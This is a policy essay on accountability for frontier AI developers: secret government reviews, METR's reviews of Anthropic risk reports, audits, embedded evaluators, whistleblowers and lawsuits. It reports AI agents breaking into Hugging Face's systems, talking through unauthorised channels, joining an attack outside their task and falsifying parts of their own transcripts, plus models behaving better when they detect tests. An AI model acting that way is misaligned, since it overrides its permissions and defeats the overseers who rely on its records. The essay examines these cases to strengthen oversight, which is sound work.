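
The critics worry mostly about how private exchange affects the government. One risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Even without bribery, officials who hear only from a few large companies may start to share their view of what is reasonable. The coalition warns in its letter that a framework known only to the largest companies could encourage capture and entrench those companies' position.

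The fact that three of those companies edited the draft doesn't by itself show capture. Nobody calls it capture when WTO members comment on each other's draft rules, because every member can see the drafts. The problem in Washington is that the companies' competitors could not do the same, and nobody else can compare the draft with the final text to see what the edits changed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out on the day of the August briefing that a small developer may have to decide whether to opt in to a review without knowing its terms.

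Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) makes a more direct charge of favouritism. It argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get access, and that this administration has a record of rewarding and punishing companies. The claim about releases overstates the order, which rules out compulsory approval, but the concern about access is fair. De Mooy, a policy consultant, writes that roughly 100 organisations had been approved for early access under unpublished criteria. Early access lets a bank start repairing its systems before banks without it.

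No public evidence shows that officials chose the list unfairly, but secrecy makes it almost impossible to find out whether they did. It also prevents honest officials from proving that they were fair. The five senators made a similar argument about the restrictions on Anthropic, writing in a passage quoted by CyberScoop that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" if the process is opaque or unpredictable. They feared in particular that customers would turn to Chinese models to avoid being cut off without warning.

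In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that secret reviews fail at their main task. A second party evaluates a model to tell people whether the company's safety claims are sound. If the public doesn't know who the evaluators are, what criteria they used or what they found, it has to take their word as well as the company's.

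This objection is strong if the aim is public trust, but the order's stated aim is security. Officials can warn hospitals about a software flaw without telling anyone how they rated the model that found it. The review might therefore improve security and still do nothing to hold the company publicly accountable. The danger is that companies will present it as public accountability. When a chief executive calls a review "productive", customers may conclude that the government found the model safe, and nobody who knows otherwise is obliged to correct them.

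### Public thresholds and secret methods

Most of the arguments for secrecy concern what companies and officials tell each other, and they are much weaker as reasons for hiding the rules. Export controls show that a government can publish its rules while keeping other information secret, even for weapons-related technology. De Mooy points out that American export rules have for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length or hardware processing speed, so that companies could work out their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes the same for AI, with a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, followed by classified tests.

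The analogy is imperfect because skill at cyberattacks, unlike key length, is not a number that anyone can check. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, and De Mooy herself notes that a developer can stay just below a limit or make a model more capable after training with little extra computation. A public capability threshold would be more relevant, but companies might train models to score just under it. A hostile state might also learn from it which attacks American officials fear most.

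A rough public screen can deal with much of this. It only has to specify that Tamarind should submit a model for government review if the model is above a certain size or can break into a company network unaided. Officials then use classified tests to decide whether the model is covered, and Tamarind can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen. The screen will miss some developers, which is a reason for officials to revise it often and in public.

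However, published thresholds do not guarantee government restraint. De Mooy's model of openness is export-control law, but the government also used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's models, which is her example of unpredictable power. She therefore also wants a time limit after which release is the default, a written explanation for the developer, and a right of appeal to another authority.

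### What could be published

A government could disclose a good deal about a confidential exchange without revealing its contents. The table draws on De Mooy's proposals and adds a row for disagreements.

| | Publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The kinds of capability that trigger a review, and the standard of evidence | The test questions and the detailed scoring |
| Timetable | When the clock starts, the maximum length, and every extension | Interim findings |
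| Participants | The developers that took part, and the organisations with early access and why they qualified | The names of individual testers |
| Outcome | Whether the model went ahead, went ahead with conditions, or faced a delay or restriction | The weaknesses that the tests exposed |
| Disagreements | Whether officials objected, on which subject, and whether the company released the model anyway | The technical evidence on each side |

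The first two rows should be uncontroversial, and the EU already publishes much of what belongs in them. In October, American agencies showed that they can write publicly about the most capable models. The NSA and two civilian agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

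Participants and outcomes are harder to disclose. Naming the companies that took part would also reveal which ones didn't, putting pressure on them to join a voluntary scheme. Annual statistics would put less pressure on companies, but with perhaps half a dozen developers at the frontier, readers could often guess which company a figure described. A government might reasonably publish some outcomes a few months late, once defenders have fixed the flaws a review found. American policy is currently moving toward less disclosure. De Mooy reports that, days after the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian body for testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

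Disagreements would be the most valuable thing to publish and the hardest to get. Suppose officials tell Tamarind that its one-hour test was too short, and Tamarind releases the model anyway. One sentence recording this would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and would show the security researcher, a journalist or a legislator what to ask about. But companies would dispute the wording, and officials who wanted to stay on good terms with them might stop objecting in writing. The WTO's numbered trade concerns avoid part of this problem, because no official has to decide which disagreements to mention.

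Officials could also promise all of this and then quietly stop doing it. De Mooy proposes that a missed report be referred to Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, and that after repeated failures the government lose its authority to run the reviews until Congress renews it.

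## Independent checking of company claims

The AI Office can demand a developer's records and American agencies can test its models, but the public learns little from either. People outside government who want to know whether a company's safety claims are true usually have to rely on someone else, such as a researcher who reviews the company's report, an auditor, an evaluator who works in its offices, or an employee who decides to talk.

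The value of an independent check depends on who chooses and pays the checker, what the checker may see and publish, and what happens if the checker disagrees with the company. Good terms on one of these points do not make up for bad terms on another. For example, an unpaid expert with complete access is of little use to the public if the company can stop her from publishing.

| Type of check | Who chooses and pays | What the checker sees | What the checker may publish | If the checker disagrees |
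|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report | The company chooses; METR, which has done several, takes no fee | The report, often with material missing from the public version | A review, which the company can usually redact | The company decides whether to revise its report |
| Review of compliance with a framework | The company | Records of the steps the company took | Whatever the contract allows | The company decides what to change |
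| Audit under the White House's Joint Commitment | The company | The company's internal controls and the team that runs them | The companies have not promised publication | A committee of the company's board considers the auditor's report |
| Evaluators inside the company | The company decides whom to admit | Much of what employees see | Depends on the terms of access | Depends on the terms of access |
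| Whistleblowing | Nobody chooses the whistleblower | Whatever the job involves | The law protects reports to certain authorities | An authority can investigate |

Each kind of checker would find something different in Tamarind's one-hour test. A reviewer of its risk report could point out that a low score after an hour is weak evidence. Someone checking compliance with the framework would find nothing wrong, because Tamarind promised to run a test and ran one. An auditor with the test logs might discover a longer run that the company had left out of the system card. An evaluator working inside the company could have objected before the release, and a Tamarind engineer may have known about the problem all along.

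### Reviewing the company's argument

Outsiders have more than once reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it.

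Like the system card for the same model, the report relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had asked whether the model could replace researchers completely, when a model that only makes researchers much faster could also make the danger arrive sooner.

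METR also found that Anthropic's summary had wrongly counted one person's blank answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but nobody could have discovered it from the summary alone.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. This was reasonable in May, but Anthropic had to decide on the release in February, without that evidence. Outside reviews that come three months after a release can improve the next report but can't affect the release decision.

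METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the first. This was a good choice, because reviewing only the corrected report would have hidden what the reviewers had found. In March, METR had also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

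#### A disagreement with the evidence removed

METR's later work on Anthropic was more extensive and harder for readers to check. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached the point of compressing two years of AI progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company invited METR to look into that claim. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with access to staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models.

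METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also thought the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' findings, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

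An outside checker should publicise disputes like this one, about whether a company has passed a limit in its own framework. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.

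Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that a detailed account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help competitors speed up theirs and worsen the risk METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and nobody independent decided which passages were dangerous. A second evaluator or a regulator could read the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors, then report whether it supports METR's conclusion.

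Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of the acceleration, including where it stands against its framework, so the company decides the matter when a reviewer disagrees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The terms of these reviews vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, and no participant had the right to approve the industry-wide publication, although METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.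 But when a company can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones it did not veto, so published reviews are weaker evidence of how often reviewers object than they seem.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI knew far more about the break-in than anyone else and had the most to lose from a full account. It described parts of the episode at Black Hat, a security conference, and published a technical report on 26 August. Three outsiders published their own report the same day: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research.

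OpenAI's report covered its own investigation and the measures it planned to take, and the company had already described related incidents before and after the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concentrated on why the models acted as they did and how far they worked together. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so the two reports together do not show that outsiders confirmed OpenAI's account.

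#### What the outsiders could see

OpenAI invited the researchers and agreed the terms with them on 29 July. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there over nearly three weeks. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

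They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

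The agreement limited them to seven questions, such as which models were involved and whether the agents had tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The answer was yes, because many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI stood to benefit from that answer, which moves some of the blame from the model to the test, but anyone who wanted to prevent another incident would also need to know it. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported that METR would want a full investigation to cover the causes and the fixes, and thought it could take weeks or months.

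#### What they added

OpenAI used the outside researchers' work in its own report, so nobody outside the company can say exactly who discovered what. The researchers' clearest contribution was to point out gaps in the records OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that tends to find agents whose part in an incident is already understood. In response to the researchers' criticism, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, chosen because the agents had used the main unauthorised channel for talking to one another.

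The researchers then tested whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their data wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages on that channel. This check let the outsiders measure completeness themselves rather than rely on a company's promise that it had handed over everything important.

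With the fuller records, the researchers could see that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. They also found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

That last finding matters for accountability because companies have a reason to prefer some explanations to others. According to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that misconfigured tests best explained why its models had entered three organisations' systems, and later walked the letter back. Someone outside the company who reads the transcripts can judge whether a model misunderstood its situation or understood it and carried on.

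#### What they had to take on trust

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers found that their AI assistants had missed a large amount of data and made up differences between two datasets, and they could not rule out that the assistants had misled them deliberately.

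The records were also not fully reliable. Most transcripts seemed to omit a small part of what the agent had done, and some appeared to end early. More than 7 percent contained small passages that the agents themselves had falsified, apparently as experiments. The researchers found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out. For the period before 6 July, they had only one transcript and OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

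OpenAI could also redact anything in the report that was not already public. It let the researchers quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company quoted more than a hundred. It also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained. The researchers said that, apart from the redactions they had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

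Their most revealing disclosure, in a footnote, is that they knew a report that went badly for OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. They had taken no money, so the pressure came entirely from needing access again. Air accident investigators are in a better position. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an airline's invitation and chooses its own questions.

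### Compliance reviews and audits

A compliance review checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework, which is narrower than checking whether the reasoning in a risk report supports its conclusion. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for an outside party, commissioned by Anthropic, to review compliance with the main procedural commitments about once a year. Such reviews are useful for finding missed deadlines and skipped tests, but the company writes its own commitments and can make a review easier to pass by weakening them.

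In a full audit, the auditor measures the company against a standard, chooses which records to open, tests some of them and gives a formal opinion. Financial auditors apply agreed accounting rules. AI auditors have no equivalent, so laws on AI audits have to settle what the auditor should measure as well as who may conduct the audit.

An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the Act. The state's other two proposals focus on the auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would require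 AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make it possible to identify and exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't specify what auditors should check.

Singer and colleagues count Illinois among the states that have followed California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, so an auditor can check a developer's published account of its compliance. But when the audit measures compliance with the developer's own framework, it has the same weakness as a compliance review, because a vague promise is as hard for an auditor to test as for a journalist.

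#### The Joint Commitment

At the federal level, the White House and several of the leading companies announced a voluntary agreement in September 2026, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Cato Institute summarises its four undertakings. Each company will:

1. set up "robust internal controls" to monitor the capabilities and behaviour of its models;
2. give an internal team the power to make sure those controls work;
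3. have an external auditor assess whether it has done both;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and consider the auditor's reports.

The Cato Institute, which generally prefers light regulation, praises the arrangement. An auditor who examines a company's procedures may find a flaw before it hurts anyone, and companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something later goes wrong, a court will have better evidence of whether the company was careless. These points seem right. The third undertaking also goes beyond what most safety frameworks contained in 2025.

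The auditor examines a company's controls rather than its claims. Tamarind might have excellent controls, with a team that checks every system card for accuracy, and still give each task only an hour. The agreement does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", so the auditor and the company will have to agree on that themselves. The agreement also does not bind companies that have not signed it, including any that reach the frontier later. Smaller developers had no part in writing the rules, which courts might treat as the industry's standard of care.

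The auditor's report goes to a committee of the audited company's directors, who have a legal duty to look after the company. A good committee could use the report to force real changes, but none of the four undertakings, as the Cato Institute describes them, gives the public a right to read it. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question and judge it, and here the forum is part of the company it judges.

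### Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

The most common objection to company-appointed auditors is that they have a reason to be lenient, since a strict auditor may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) gives unusually direct evidence for this from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

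Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but when independent teams remeasured, they found that 59 percent did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit.

The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories:

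- The regulator's scheme assigned the auditor at random, so the factory had no choice.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The old audits had therefore done harm by giving the regulator reassuring numbers about factories it might otherwise have acted against.

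The experiment made all four changes at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also concerned something that a technician can measure with an instrument and compare with a legal limit. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, and random repeat checks would not settle the disagreement. The results do transfer well to the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether the company ran a test, what score the model got, and how much time it had.

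Random assignment would be harder to copy, because only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models and METR already works with several of the companies, whereas Gujarat had plenty of firms able to sample smoke. The other changes look easier. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, as the factories effectively did, and an evaluator could rerun a random sample of a company's published tests. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by the whole industry. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body in September. Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and would certainly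 look hard for faults, but they would have reasons to exaggerate them, and few companies would want a competitor examining an unreleased model.

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates and relies on donors instead. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donor funding removes the motive the Gujarat auditors had, but METR still needs companies to give it access, and the footnote on the Hugging Face investigation shows that this dependence can influence a report.

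### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

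Evaluators who are there all year could notice things that a review cannot. They might ask why a test was scheduled for an hour, or learn that staff are worried about a model before anyone writes it down. OpenAI took 55 days to find the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. An embedded evaluator with access to the records might have found it sooner, but only if searching them was part of the job.

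By mid-November, there was little evidence of how this works in practice. Anthropic followed its pledge with an announcement on independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect it to give METR better terms than they had for their October review. METR's November reports came from an arrangement that predated the pledge and that McCandlish described as separate. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in the spring. These exercises were valuable but temporary, and they tested systems rather than how the companies behaved.

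Amodei compared his proposal to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the comparison fails and that METR cannot do the job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gave METR.

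METR's record since then weakens the argument about independence. Despite its friendly ties to Anthropic, METR contradicted the company in its November reports on a question it cared about, weeks before a planned stock market listing. The argument about authority is much stronger, because Anthropic could drop this pledge as it dropped its pledge to pause, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor.

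Evaluators with legal authority could still become too deferential to the companies they check. Carmen Segarra, who supervised Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, claimed that the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But in 2014 ProPublica published recordings that appeared to show her colleagues treating the bank with great deference. People who share an office for years tend to become considerate of one another, so rotating evaluators between companies would probably help.

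A law could at least stop companies from ending the arrangement at will. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need agreed standards, a way to tell outsiders about a failed check, and a rule that companies must fix the problems evaluators find. Otherwise she expects evaluation to become a "checkbox exercise".

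Access also creates security risks. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had not reached anything sensitive. A company that gives outsiders access to unreleased models has to trust their security as well as its own. That is a fair reason to vet evaluators and limit their number, but a weaker reason to let the company alone choose them.

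### Employees who report what they have seen

Whistleblowers differ from all the other checkers because the company neither chooses them nor sets their questions. An engineer knows which tests the team skipped and what people said in the meeting before a launch. In the Tamarind example, the engineer may be the only person who could tell the security researcher about the longer run that never appeared in the system card.

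Companies have found ways to discourage insiders from speaking out. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. In June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas much of what worried the employees broke no law.

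SB 53 partly addresses this, because the employees it covers can warn of a serious danger even if the company has broken no rule. The European AI Office also opened a confidential channel in November 2025 for reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. But SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public, so an engineer who told a journalist or the security researcher about the longer run could not rely on it.

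Whistleblowers also see only part of what happens, and some are mistaken or have a grievance. An engineer who reports that a manager dropped a longer test might not know that the manager did so because the equipment failed. Her report is therefore most useful to somebody who can demand the logs. The AI Office and an Attorney General who is already suing can do that, but a reporter generally can't.

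Embedded evaluators might learn as much as a developer's own engineers, but they work for outside groups like METR or Redwood, so they probably don't meet SB 53's definition of a covered employee. Whether an evaluator could take a concern to the Attorney General would then depend largely on the confidentiality agreement she signed in exchange for access.

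## Judgement and penalties

An engineer can report a missing test log to California's Attorney General, who has the power to sue the company. The penalties the company could face depend on which law the Attorney General uses, and each law requires different proof.

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they must show | Penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | A large developer broke its framework, failed to publish or report, or made a materially false statement | Up to $1 million per violation | A watchdog's complaint, but no announced case |
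| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders and repayment; in public cases, also up to $2,500 per violation | Two lawsuits in November 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | A binding order, and fines for breaking the order | An industry-wide investigation |
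| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A deliberate or negligent breach of the Act, or a failure to answer properly | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |
| Reputation | Anyone | Whatever persuades people | Lost staff, customers and goodwill | Frequent |

### A watchdog's complaint

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. In February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework has extra safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's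 claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own staff. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

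To win, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court either that the Midas Project had read the sentence correctly or that the model did have long-range autonomy. Autonomy would be hard to prove because most of the evidence is OpenAI's own. Courts routinely settle disputes about what a sentence means. But if a court gave an unclear promise the meaning its author preferred, a company could change what its framework requires without changing the text. Contract law addresses this problem by reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule.

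The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and by mid-November it had announced no case over the model. This secrecy protects companies from publicity about accusations that may be baseless. It also prevents the Midas Project, which compared the release with the framework, from finding out whether anyone with the power to act agreed with it.

### California sues OpenAI

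Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws other than SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. SB 53 would have been a poor fit. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that its assurances about testing had little to do with catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. The Act's only penalty for violating a framework is also a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works.

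Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

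OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had found no other incident as severe (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has ruled on the dispute.

The fines alone would be small for OpenAI. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two OpenAI companies that Bonta named, the maximum would be $400,000. Counting every misleading statement separately would raise the total, but the other remedies Bonta wants probably matter more. He has asked for court orders and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

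The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI answered the state's questions. Bonta served a subpoena in October, a month after announcing a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI sent back a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri denied stonewalling and said the company had briefed the office several times. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the company's published technical and independent reports as evidence of openness. Both accounts could be true, because a company can publish a great deal without answering a prosecutor's questions.

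The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get information. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that the public may see little of it if the two sides settle before trial. Fifteen other states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

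All this depends on an official who is able and willing to sue. Bonta's office planned in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Willingness may be harder to ensure than ability. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite the state's financial interest, but another attorney general might not.

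Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of thousands of incidents in which models acted outside human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The case is about dangerous conduct more than broken promises. Unlike the Attorney General, the groups will also have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

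### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A published promise can create legal risk even where no AI law exists. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. The agency must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

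In the best-known example, the FTC charged in 2011 that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order. A first broken promise can therefore bring no fine, but the resulting order can make later violations very expensive.

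If Tamarind told its customers that it tests every new model for cyberattack skills and then skipped one, the FTC could bring the same kind of case. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and although Tamarind might argue that nobody chooses a chatbot for its cyber tests, a bank that buys AI services may well care about them. A statement that Tamarind "aims to" test its models would be much harder to prove false.

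The Cato Institute sees FTC enforcement as the hidden strength of the Joint Commitment that leading companies made at the White House, because the FTC could punish a company that publicly promised internal controls and didn't build them. But it worries about how much discretion this gives the government. The agreement does not settle whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit, or whether officials would wait for a court before using other measures, such as export controls. These concerns are fair, because the government can pressure a company without first proving that it did anything wrong.

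On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters an investigation that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC usually keeps such inquiries confidential until it sues or closes them, so the companies have no public accusation to answer. Detrow and Myrow note that these investigations can take years.

States have their own deception laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on ten counts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Florida alleges that the company concealed serious risks from the public. One allegation closely resembles the problem with Tamarind's one-hour test. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state claims that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model in one week, that Altman overruled safety staff who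 wanted longer, and that the company's preparedness team later admitted the process was "squeezed".

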